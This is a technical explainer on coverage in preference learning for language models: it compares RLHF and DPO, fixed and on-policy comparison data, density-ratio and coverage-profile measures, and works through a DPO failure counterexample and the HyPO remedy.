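# Data Coverage in Preference Learning: Fixed Comparison Datasets, On-Policy Sampling and Exploration

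## How models learn from comparisons, and where the comparisons come from

Preference learning is a stage in training a large language model that comes after the model has learned to predict text and, in most cases, after further training on written demonstrations of good answers. A person, or another model standing in for one, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many of these choices makes the model more likely to write responses of the preferred kind. A well-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI adapted from its model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

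A comparison dataset covers a limited set of responses. The model can write vastly more, and after training it will mostly write responses that nobody has compared with anything. For the method to work, the model must learn something about these responses from the comparisons in the dataset. How much it learns depends on the training method and on which model wrote the compared responses.

### The Bradley-Terry model

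Theorists call a language model a policy, a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The prompt x is the situation and the whole response y is the action, so π(y | x) is the probability that the policy π produces y given x. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) consider treating the whole response as one action a reasonable simplification, even though a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because the tokens already written fully determine the state of the process. Prompts come from a distribution ρ. A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as the winner, y_w, and the other as the loser, y_l. The labeller may be a person, a language model or a separate scoring model.

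Labellers disagree, and quite often. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts, and found that even the paper's own authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on two of the tasks, where guessing would give 25%. It therefore makes sense to treat a label as a random draw whose odds depend on the quality of the two responses. The Bradley-Terry model, which nearly all of this literature assumes, does so in the simplest way. It supposes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes, and that

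P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1, the first wins with probability σ(1), or about 73%. With a gap of 3, the probability is about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so we can learn only the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt from comparisons. The model also excludes circular preferences, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Song and colleagues accept that restriction to keep the analysis simple.

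### The objective and its solution

It would be risky to look simply for the policy with the highest reward, since the reward is only an estimate. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood before preference training:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π || π_ref).

The expectation E runs over prompts from ρ and responses from π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π || π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from π, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the estimated reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

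This objective has an exact solution:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, a normalizing constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by β and combining the terms into one logarithm gives log Z(x) − KL(π || π⋆) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ maximizes the objective.

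To see what β does, suppose only two responses are possible, A with reward 2 and B with reward 1, and π_ref generates A 20% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy π⋆ generates A about 40% of the time. With β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, it generates A 99.98% of the time. Because the formula multiplies the reference probabilities, a response that π_ref never generates also has probability zero under π⋆, whatever its reward.

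Symbols differ from paper to paper. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, write π_0 for the reference policy and γ in place of β. Ziegler and colleagues use ρ for the reference policy, while Song and colleagues use ρ for the distribution of prompts.

### Two ways to train on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) approaches this solution in two steps. The first step fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded labels under the Bradley-Terry formula, with the network's output in place of r. In the second step, the policy writes responses and the reward model scores them, so nobody needs to read them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then shifts the policy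 towards responses whose score remains high after β · log(π/π_ref) is subtracted. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on labellers' rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

In RLHF, the reward model generalizes from the comparisons to new responses. It assigns a score to any text, but its score for text unlike its training data is an extrapolation. Ziegler and colleagues recognized early that this becomes a problem once the policy has moved far from the model that wrote the compared responses, because the reward model must then score a kind of text it was not trained on.

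Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the solution above, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

In this form Z(x) is a nuisance, because it is a sum over every possible response and is expensive even to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

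P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π⋆(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π⋆(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that two language models assign to two known responses, and a computer can calculate those directly. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π⋆, and asking for the π that makes the recorded labels most probable, gives the DPO loss:

L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))].

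The average now runs over the pairs in the dataset. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both ratios are 1 and the policy's implied prediction for every pair is 50%. When β is small, predicting even a modest preference requires a large change in the policy. To predict a 73% win at β = 0.1, training has to raise the odds of the winner against the loser by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

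DPO and RLHF start from the same objective but treat responses missing from the dataset differently, although several early papers, as Song and colleagues note, described the two methods as equivalent in theory. RLHF can sample a missing response, score it with the reward model (rightly or wrongly) and measure its contribution to the KL penalty. The DPO loss has no term for such a response. The response's probability changes during training only as a side effect, because all responses share the same network and their probabilities have to sum to one.

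### Where the comparisons come from

So far we have assumed that the pairs already exist. In practice, someone has to choose which responses to compare, and that choice involves two questions that are easy to confuse.

Comparison data varies in whether labellers keep comparing new responses during training and in who wrote the responses. If all the comparisons exist before training and none are added, they form a fixed dataset, also called offline data. Pairs written by the current policy are on-policy data, while pairs from another model, a person or an earlier state of the same policy are off-policy data. Fixed datasets are often off-policy because the policy changes with every update and the dataset does not. New comparisons are often on-policy, but they can involve responses from any source. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proposes an exploration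 algorithm that collects new labels in every round for pairs in which the current policy wrote one response and π_ref wrote the other.

Four familiar methods differ on the two questions. The table includes the last column because RLHF updates the policy on different responses from the ones labellers compare.

| Recipe | New comparisons during training? | Who wrote the compared responses? | Which responses update the policy? |
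|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | No | Other models | The compared ones |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | No | Usually π_ref or a similar model | The current policy's own, with scores from the reward model |
| Online DPO | Yes | The current policy | The compared ones |
| DPO on a dataset sampled once from π_ref | No | π_ref, which is the current policy only at the first update | The compared ones |

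The original DPO experiments fall into two of these rows. For a task of writing film reviews with positive sentiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 openings from their own reference model, formed six pairs per opening, and labelled the pairs with a sentiment classifier. For dialogue, they reused a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unidentified large model. They had no suitable reference policy for these data, so they made one by training an off-the-shelf model on the winning responses. They recommend doing this whenever the model behind a dataset is unavailable, because it reduces the mismatch between π_ref and the true source of the data. It cannot remove the mismatch, and it does not stop the policy from later moving away from both π_ref and that source.

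Researchers disagree about whether RLHF with a frozen reward model is online or offline. Song and colleagues call it online because the policy trains on its own samples. Xie and colleagues call the same two-step procedure offline because it uses no comparisons beyond the original dataset. Ziegler and colleagues also used "offline" when the reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs, although their policy sampled its own responses throughout. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds no agreed definition in the field and classifies the method as online because it counts the reward model's output as a signal from the environment. *BPO* (2024), a paper on online alignment, makes a finer distinction, calling a method online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the model and on-policy only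 if it consistently trains on samples from the current one.

The two questions have separate consequences, and Ziegler and colleagues ran a comparison that isolates the first. In both arms the policy learned from its own samples, but in one arm labellers also kept judging new outputs, and the reward model was retrained on their judgments 19 times. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy with the refreshed reward model 71% of the time. On simpler tasks of continuing a text in a given style, the new comparisons made no visible difference. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open chat models, describes collecting new comparisons as routine practice. Annotators compared outputs of the latest models before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on text from a policy that has changed since the reward model was trained.

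*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second question, using "online" for sampling from the current policy and "offline" for training on a fixed dataset. In its set-up, the online method's scoring model learns from the same comparisons that the offline method trains on. The online policy therefore gets no new human judgements, and it is not obvious in advance that it should do better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, new samples return true rewards, so the online advantage would need little explanation.

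In each round of online DPO, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, a labeller picks one, and the DPO loss updates the policy. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, made this affordable by using a language model as the labeller. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss as the ordinary DPO loss, with pairs drawn from the current policy. Kim and colleagues analyse a version that trains each round on only the newest batch, while the version of Xie and colleagues accumulates pairs across rounds, so after a few rounds most of the data come from earlier states of the policy and are, strictly, off-policy.

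A dataset sampled once from π_ref costs less, since the labelling can finish before training begins. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) mixes such a batch with existing off-policy pairs and counts it as on-policy, because its definition includes samples from recent checkpoints. Under the stricter definition, the batch is on-policy only at the first update. How soon this matters depends on β and on how rare the good responses are. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, suppose instead that A's reward is two points above B's and that π_ref writes A only once in a million attempts. The best policy now writes A 99.8% of the time. But a dataset with a handful of samples per prompt will almost certainly contain only pairs of Bs, and training on those cannot show that A is better.

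Sampling from the current policy does not immediately solve this problem, because online DPO also starts from π_ref and in its first round would have the same one-in-a-million chance of finding A. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey that places online preference optimization midway between training on fixed comparisons and full reinforcement learning, also notes that the method is still limited by what the model produces.

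## How coverage is measured

Theorists measure coverage with the density ratio π(y | x) / μ(y | x), which is the probability that the policy π produces response y to prompt x, divided by the probability that the data source μ produces it. When the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy, μ is π_ref. If the ratio is 90, the policy produces the response ninety times as often as the data source does, so the dataset contains little evidence about a response the policy produces often.

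Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy π_ref generates them with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the trained policy generates them with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The density ratios are 0.08, 0.13 and 90. If each pair consists of two independent samples from π_ref, about 2 pairs in 100 compare the third response with another one (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). A thousand labelled pairs for this prompt would therefore contain only about twenty comparisons involving the response that the trained policy generates 90% of the time.

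### From error on the data to error under the policy

Say that the learned reward is correct for the first two responses and one point too high for the third. Its average error on samples from π_ref is 0.01, which fresh comparisons from the same source would hardly reveal. On samples from the new policy the average error is 0.90. The general relation takes one line. For any error e(y) that is never negative,

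E_π[e] = Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · e(y) ≤ max(π/μ) · E_μ[e].

In the example, the bound is 90 × 0.01 = 0.90, which equals the true error. Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset all use some version of this step. Training can reduce the error under μ because the data come from μ, and the coverage coefficient limits how many times larger the error under π can be.

The maximum ratio is a blunt instrument, because one very rare response can make it enormous. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a version based on an average:

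E_π[e] ≤ √(C · E_μ[e²]), where C = E_π[π/μ].

Here C is the density ratio averaged over the policy's own responses. In the example, C is 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.13 + 0.90 × 90, or about 81, and the bound is again 0.90. The squared error on the data typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons, so the error under the policy scales as √(C/n). A policy with twice the C needs twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

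Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this average with μ = π_ref and connect it to the χ² divergence, which they define with a factor of one half:

χ²(π || π_ref) = ½ · E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

Expanding the square gives C = 1 + 2χ², so χ² is about 40 in the example. (Under the other common definition, which omits the factor of ½, C = 1 + χ².) Huang and colleagues argue that χ² is the right measure because it indicates how well a reward model's accuracy under π_ref will transfer to π. The KL divergence does not indicate this, because its logarithm compresses the large ratios that cause trouble. Three changes to a policy show how much the measures can differ. In the last two rows, every other response loses probability in proportion.

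| Change from π_ref to π | Maximum ratio | Average ratio C | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three-response example | 90 | 81 | 3.8 |
| One response goes from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.006 |
| One response goes from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.13 |

KL is never larger than log C, and C is never larger than the maximum ratio. However, a small KL does not guarantee a small C, and a small C does not guarantee a small maximum ratio. In the second row, the maximum ratio overstates the problem because the policy almost never writes the response in question, so a wrong reward there has little effect. In the third row, a KL divergence of 0.13 would suggest a negligible change, but once in every hundred attempts the policy now writes a response that the data almost certainly do not contain.

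### Every policy, or one good policy

These coefficients come from offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good behaviour from a fixed record of earlier behaviour. Song and colleagues trace the strictest form of the condition to a 2008 paper by Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári, while Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original definition to Munos in 2003. In offline reinforcement learning, an action also affects which situations come next, so the ratio compares how often a policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there with how often that situation and action occur together in the data. In preference learning, the prompts do not depend on the policy, so only the ratio for responses remains.

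Chen and Jiang require one constant C to bound this ratio for every policy that anyone could follow, and the number of samples in their guarantees grows in proportion to C. This is all-policy coverage. They also asked whether a clever choice of data could make the condition unnecessary. Their counterexample is a tree in which every path ends in a coin flip, fair everywhere except at one leaf with slightly better odds. With A choices at each of H levels there are A^H leaves, and finding the good one takes a number of samples of that order, whatever data the learner collects. Bad coverage can thus be a feature of the problem as well as of the dataset. (Theorists call the best coefficient that any choice of data could achieve coverability.)

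All-policy coverage is a strict requirement, and much of it is unnecessary for finding a good policy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions, where the data contain plenty of the good one and hardly any of the bad one. Finding a good policy should be easy, yet the coefficient is huge because it is a maximum over all policies, including one that always takes the bad action.

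In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) replaced the maximum over all policies with the coefficient of a single policy, usually the best. If the best policy always takes one action, its coefficient C⋆ is 1 divided by that action's share of the data. When C⋆ is at least 2, they prove that a cautious algorithm loses at most about √(C⋆/N) in reward after N observations, and that no algorithm can improve on this worst-case bound by more than logarithmic factors. For a best response with a 1% share, C⋆ is 100, and reducing the loss to about 0.1 takes on the order of 10,000 observations. Their learner sees rewards directly, so learning from comparisons would require more data.

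Covering the best policy does not protect an algorithm that is not cautious and simply picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider a best action that always gives a reward of ½ and many others that give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. Even if nearly all the data concern the best action, one of the others may appear once, happen to give 1, and so have the highest average in the dataset. They prove that for any sample size from 500 upwards there is a problem of this general kind in which the best action makes up more than 90% of the data on average, but picking the action with the highest average still gives an expected reward nearly 0.3 below that of the best action.

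A dataset has a separate coverage coefficient for each policy, and the training method determines which coefficients matter. As Huang and colleagues summarize the theory, methods that discount poorly supported responses can obtain guarantees based on the coefficient of one good policy. Guarantees for methods that optimize the estimated reward directly usually depend on the largest coefficient of any policy the method might return. Song and colleagues also use an intermediate condition that applies only to policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref.

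### Counting only differences in reward

The change-of-distribution step above assumed that training reduces the error in the reward of each single response. Comparisons cannot do this, since they reveal only differences in reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore defined a coefficient from differences alone. Let r⋆ be the true reward, and let

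Δ(y, y′) = [r⋆(y) − r⋆(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]

be the error that a candidate reward r makes about the gap between two responses. The pairwise coefficient is the largest value, over all candidate rewards, of

E[Δ(y, y′)] with y from π and y′ from a baseline policy, divided by √(E[Δ(y, y′)²]) with both responses from the data,

or zero if that is larger. The numerator is the mistake that matters when someone decides whether π beats the baseline, and the denominator is the mistake that the dataset can detect. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes the same coefficient for prompts and responses, and stresses that it depends on the baseline as well as on the policy.

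If the policy and the baseline are the same, the coefficient is zero, since they tie under every reward. Zhan and colleagues point out that this has no counterpart in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. If the baseline is the data source, the coefficient is at most the square root of the maximum density ratio. Because the coefficient is on a square-root scale, the number of comparisons needed scales with its square.

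In the three-response example, if π_ref is the baseline, both responses in each pair come from π_ref, and any reward is allowed, then the largest possible value is √((C − 1)/2) = √40, or about 6.3. Its square is exactly the χ² divergence as Huang and colleagues define it, so the two measures agree in this simple case.

Zhan and colleagues' guarantee includes a second factor, separate from coverage. It is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the possible reward gaps. The slope matters because a reward gap can be estimated only from how often each response wins, and when one response nearly always wins, even a large change in the gap hardly changes that frequency. The factor is 4 if all gaps are close to zero and about 22 if they can reach 3 points. The number of comparisons required grows with the square of this factor.

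### Long responses and shared features

Three responses are easy to cover, but real responses are strings of tokens, and the density ratio of a string is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If a policy raises the probability of a token from 0.60 to 0.63, the ratio is 1.05, a change nobody would notice in the text. But a ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives a ratio of about 17,000 for the whole response, and at each of 1,000 tokens it gives more than 10²¹. The corresponding KL contribution adds across tokens instead of multiplying, so it is only 9.8 nats over the 200 tokens.

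A small coverage coefficient at each token does not guarantee learning from comparisons of whole responses. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning can often measure coverage step by step because it observes a reward after every step, whereas a comparison label records only which response won, not which steps made it better. Zhan and colleagues construct problems in which the coefficient is C at each of H steps and C^H for the whole sequence. They then prove that, for some problems with a small coefficient per step, the error stays above a fixed level however many comparisons are collected, even if the true reward is just a sum of rewards for single steps.

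These worst cases allow a reward to take unrelated values on any two responses, so a comparison between two essays would give no information about a third that differs from the first by a comma. Real reward models and policies are networks that represent similar responses in similar ways, so what they learn from one response carries over to others. The standard mathematical model of this assumes that the reward is linear in a list of features, r(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), θ⟩, where φ(x, y) is a vector that describes the response and θ holds the unknown weights. The data then have to cover directions in feature space, which is a far smaller task than covering responses.

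Zhan and colleagues give the coefficient for this case as

C_lin = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

where v is the average feature vector under the policy minus the average under the baseline, and Σ is the average of (φ(y) − φ(y′))(φ(y) − φ(y′))ᵀ over the pairs in the dataset. A shift of the policy is cheap in directions in which the compared responses differ a lot, and expensive in directions in which they barely differ.

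Suppose the three responses in the example contain zero, one and two correct facts, respectively, and each fact adds the same unknown amount to the reward. The average count is 0.41 under π_ref and 1.85 under π, so v is 1.44. The average squared difference within a pair is 0.52, which makes the coefficient about 2.0 instead of 6.3. The number of comparisons needed falls with the square of the coefficient, which drops from 40 to 4. Fewer comparisons are needed because 47% of pairs compare the first response with the second. The learner uses these pairs to estimate the value of one correct fact, then applies that value to the third response, which rarely appears in the data.

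If the third response also contains an insult that the feature does not count, the same extrapolation produces a wrong estimate with high confidence. The saving relies on the assumption that the true reward depends on the features in the supposed way, and nobody has a list of features known to satisfy this in real text. Song and colleagues similarly argue that DPO can raise the probability of excellent responses absent from the dataset when there is suitable shared structure, but can raise the probability of poor ones when there isn't.

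Kim and colleagues use another feature-based coefficient, the smallest C for which the features vary at most C times as much under the target policy as under the sampling policy, in every direction. It never exceeds the maximum density ratio and may be far smaller. In the example it is only 0.87, because it compares the spread of each policy's features around its own average and disregards the distance between the two averages. A single number for "the coverage" of a dataset therefore means little until one knows which error it is supposed to control. (Kim and colleagues also define a local version, which takes the worst case over sampling policies near the target.)

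Structure can also keep the density ratio small. Chen and Jiang describe an agent that sees camera images of a maze with few positions. The number of possible images may be unlimited, but if the position alone determines how likely each image is, the image probabilities cancel and the ratio depends only on the positions. Something similar could hold for text if two policies word a given answer in the same way and differ only in how often they choose it. The wording probabilities would then cancel, however long the response is. In practice, training changes style as well as content, so the cancellation is partial at best.

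### The coverage profile

A more recent measure keeps the whole distribution of density ratios, where the coefficients reduce it to one number. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model π̂ for a target distribution π as

Cov_N(π || π̂) = the probability, for y sampled from π, that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N.

For each N, the profile is the share of the target's responses that the model produces at most 1/N as often as the target does. In the three-response example, with π as the target and π_ref as the model, the profile is 0.90 for every N from 1 to 90 and zero for larger N.

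The N in Cov_N refers to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. For tasks in which a response is either right or wrong, Chen and colleagues prove that, with a number of draws proportional to N, the gap in success rate between the target policy and best-of-N is of the order of Cov_N in the worst case. Suppose only the third response is right. Ten samples from π_ref include it about 10% of the time, a hundred samples 63% of the time, and 161 samples 80% of the time, which is within ten points of π's 90% success rate with a single sample.

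When the pairs are sampled from the model, the same threshold determines whether a labeller sees a good response at all. But best-of-N assumes a scorer that identifies the right answer whenever it appears. A preference learner has to estimate the reward from noisy labels, and usually needs a good response to appear more than once to do so.

The profile is also more sensible than the other measures when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives zero probability to a response that the target produces once in a thousand times. The maximum ratio, the average ratio and the KL divergence from target to model are all infinite. The profile is 0.001 for every N, which matches the possible loss, since the model can miss at most one success in a thousand.

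A small KL divergence guarantees a good profile, but only weakly. Chen and colleagues show that Cov_N is at most KL / log(N/e) for N of at least e, which suggests drawing about exp(KL/ε) samples to come within ε of the target. For the three-response example with ε = 0.1, that is about 4 × 10¹⁶ samples, although 161 are enough. The discrepancy grows with sequence length. In their experiments on a synthetic graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence between the data and the trained model grew in proportion to length, while the profile at the end of training did not depend on it. During training, the KL divergence kept improving even when the profile got worse, and for large N the profile was the better predictor of best-of-N success. These models learned by predicting text, not from preferences, so the result does not show that preference training avoids the length effect.

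### What can be computed for a real model

The density ratio for a given response is easy to compute when both models' probabilities are accessible. Its logarithm is the sum of the token log-probabilities under one model minus the sum under the other. Averaging this difference over samples from the policy estimates the KL divergence, which is why training runs commonly report it. The average ratio C is much harder to estimate because rare responses can dominate it. In the last row of the table above, 1% of the policy's responses account for almost all of C = 10,000. A sample of 50 responses includes none of this 1% about 60% of the time, and the estimate is then about 1. The maximum ratio is even harder to estimate because samples only give a lower bound on it.

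Often one of the two distributions is unknown. Public preference datasets may mix responses from models that nobody can query, as in the dialogue data used by Rafailov and colleagues, which leaves μ(y | x) unknown. The best policy is also unknown, since training is meant to find it. In the method of Huang and colleagues, the ideal penalty strength depends on the coefficients and true rewards of candidate policies, and they see no clear way to choose it from data. The pairwise coefficient is defined in terms of the true reward. The linear coefficient requires only the dataset and samples from the policy, once the features have been chosen.

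Chen and colleagues also note that neither the coverage profile nor the KL divergence from the data can be estimated in general, except in cases such as training on the outputs of a teacher model whose probabilities are available. Otherwise, they propose a tournament that ranks saved versions of a model using computable substitutes for the coverage profile. On the graph task, the tournament picked versions with better best-of-N success than the versions with the lowest KL divergence.

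## Why DPO on a fixed dataset needs the strongest coverage

DPO and RLHF share an objective, but DPO needs stronger coverage. Song and colleagues prove that without all-policy coverage, DPO can fail completely, however well it fits the data. For RLHF with a bounded reward model, they prove a guarantee that requires coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref. In both cases, the compared responses come from π_ref and nobody labels any new ones.

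Kim and colleagues clarify the scope of the result by stating that DPO needs all-policy coverage to turn a small loss under π_ref into a performance guarantee. A particular training run may still do well without that coverage.

### A counterexample with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy writes A half the time, B half the time and C never, so C is missing from the dataset. If β = 0.1 and the true reward of A is about 0.11 (0.1 × log 3) higher than that of B, the best policy π⋆ writes A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time.

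A policy trained with DPO implies a reward for each response, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. Suppose this implied reward is 0.01 too low for both A and B. The average squared error on the data is then 0.0001, which would normally count as excellent. But with β = 0.1, an error of this size multiplies the probability of each response by e^(−0.01/0.1), or about 0.905. The policy generates A 67.9% of the time and B 22.6% of the time, and since probabilities sum to one, the remaining 9.5% goes to C. Because π_ref never generates C, KL(π || π_ref) is infinite, and the objective J, which subtracts β times this divergence, is minus infinity.

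This policy has exactly the same DPO loss as π⋆, because the loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, and both ratios have shrunk by the same factor. Any policy that writes C with probability below 1 and divides the rest between A and B in the ratio 3 to 1 also has this loss, so a policy that writes C 99% of the time can fit the comparisons as well as π⋆ does.

Collecting more pairs from the same source would not make up for responses that the source cannot generate. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) show that, in the limit of infinitely many comparisons, the minimizer of the DPO loss reproduces the true preferences between responses the source can generate, but this result guarantees nothing about other responses. They doubt that a dataset fixed in advance can usually provide enough coverage for the most capable models.

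Other researchers had already constructed examples in which DPO favours responses that RLHF would never produce. According to Song and colleagues, those examples relied on arbitrarily large errors in the implied reward and on labellers who never disagree. Their own example requires only a small error and allows noisy labels. They also prove a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Even minimizing that loss exactly determines only the ratio of A's probability to B's.

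If all-policy coverage does hold, DPO has a guarantee:

J(π⋆) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_all · √ε).

Here ε is the average squared error of the implied reward under π_ref, and C_all is the largest density ratio that any policy could have. The proof first shows that the loss in J is at most the average error in the reward difference between a response from π⋆ and a response from π_DPO. It then applies the change-of-distribution step to both responses, which multiplies the squared error by at most C_all², and therefore its square root by at most C_all.

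The guarantee for DPO is true but useless for a real language model, because C_all is too large. C_all has to cover any policy, including one that always writes the response π_ref is least likely to write, so it equals 1 divided by the smallest probability that π_ref gives to any response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²⁴⁹ possible responses of 53 tokens, the maximum length in one of Song and colleagues' experiments. At least one of them must have a probability below 10⁻²⁴⁹, so C_all is above 10²⁴⁹.

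### Why RLHF needs less

RLHF multiplies π_ref by exp(r̂/β) and rescales, where r̂ is the learned reward. In the counterexample it therefore gives C a probability of zero, as π⋆ does. More generally, suppose that r̂ always lies between −R′ and R′. Taking the logarithm of the density ratio and averaging over the policy's own responses gives

KL(π_RLHF || π_ref) = E_π[r̂]/β − log Z ≤ (E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂])/β ≤ 2R′/β.

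The first inequality holds because Z is the average of exp(r̂/β) under π_ref, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The second holds because two averages of r̂ can differ by at most 2R′.

A bounded reward thus keeps the trained policy inside a "KL ball", the set of policies within 2R′/β of π_ref. The data need to cover only policies in this ball, and the guarantee becomes

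J(π⋆) − J(π_RLHF) = O(C_ball · √ε),

where ε is now the average squared error of the reward model, and C_ball is the largest density ratio of any policy in the ball. Since the ball is a subset of all policies, C_ball is never larger than C_all. (The best policy must lie in the ball as well, which it does if the true reward has the same bound.)

Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would also fail on the counterexample if the learned reward for an uncovered response could grow without limit. They consider this unrealistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO has no equivalent safeguard because its implied reward is the logarithm of a ratio that has no natural upper limit when π_ref can be arbitrarily small.

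RLHF and DPO also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. If an RLHF policy starts generating C, C appears in its samples and raises the penalty, whereas the DPO loss has no term for C.

### From infinite to very large

A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so suppose π_ref writes C once in a billion attempts instead of never. The faulty policy, which writes C 9.5% of the time, now has a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from π_ref. The penalty in J is only 0.18, though this still exceeds the difference in reward between A and B. The dataset still almost certainly lacks C, so DPO has no more information about C than before.

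The coefficient for RLHF, C_ball, can also be enormous. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20 nats, and the density ratio of the RLHF policy can reach e^20, or about 485 million. C_ball is larger still because its definition also counts policies within the KL limit that RLHF with this bounded reward could never return. One such policy, 20 nats from π_ref, could write the least likely 53-token response about 3.5% of the time, so C_ball would exceed 10²⁴⁷. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C_ball can be exponentially large, and their theorem is informative only if C_ball is reasonably small.

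One could use e^(2R′/β) directly instead of the ball, since it bounds the density ratios of both π⋆ and the RLHF policy and does not grow with response length. But with a coefficient of 485 million, the guarantee is meaningful only if the typical reward error is below a few billionths, which no reward model achieves.

A small calculation shows that the danger extends beyond the proof. Suppose π_ref produces a certain bad response once in 10,000 attempts. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it +1 and correctly gives every other response 0. The reward model's average squared error on samples from π_ref is only 0.0004. Yet with β = 0.1, RLHF raises the bad response's probability to 69%. The KL divergence is 5.7 nats, well below the limit of 20.

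The theory therefore shows that DPO's worst case is unbounded, while RLHF's has a very high bound. The RLHF theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum of its objective, which PPO only approximates.

Could RLHF manage with coverage of the best policy alone? Zhan and colleagues obtained such a guarantee through explicit pessimism, but Song and colleagues regard that algorithm as computationally intractable for language models. They conjecture that RLHF with an ordinary KL penalty cannot match it, because the penalty does not rule out large density ratios. (χPO, a method that changes the penalty for this reason, belongs with the cautious methods of the next section.)

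### Adding the missing penalty to DPO

If DPO goes wrong because nothing penalizes responses outside the dataset, one remedy is to sample some and penalize them. Song and colleagues do this in hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO, which minimizes

L(π) + λ · KL(π || π_ref),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss on the fixed dataset and λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of labelled pairs and computes the DPO loss. It also samples responses from the current policy, computes log(π/π_ref) for each, and treats this number as a cost to reduce by reinforcement learning. The sampled responses need no labels and no reward model.

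In the three-response example, the DPO loss is the same for every value of q, the probability of C, so even a tiny KL penalty determines q. If π_ref assigns C a probability of one in a billion, the KL divergence is smallest when q is also about one in a billion. This may help explain why a λ of only 0.0001 had a visible effect in the summarization experiments. Song and colleagues also prove that if the KL constraint holds exactly, the method has the same form of guarantee as RLHF.

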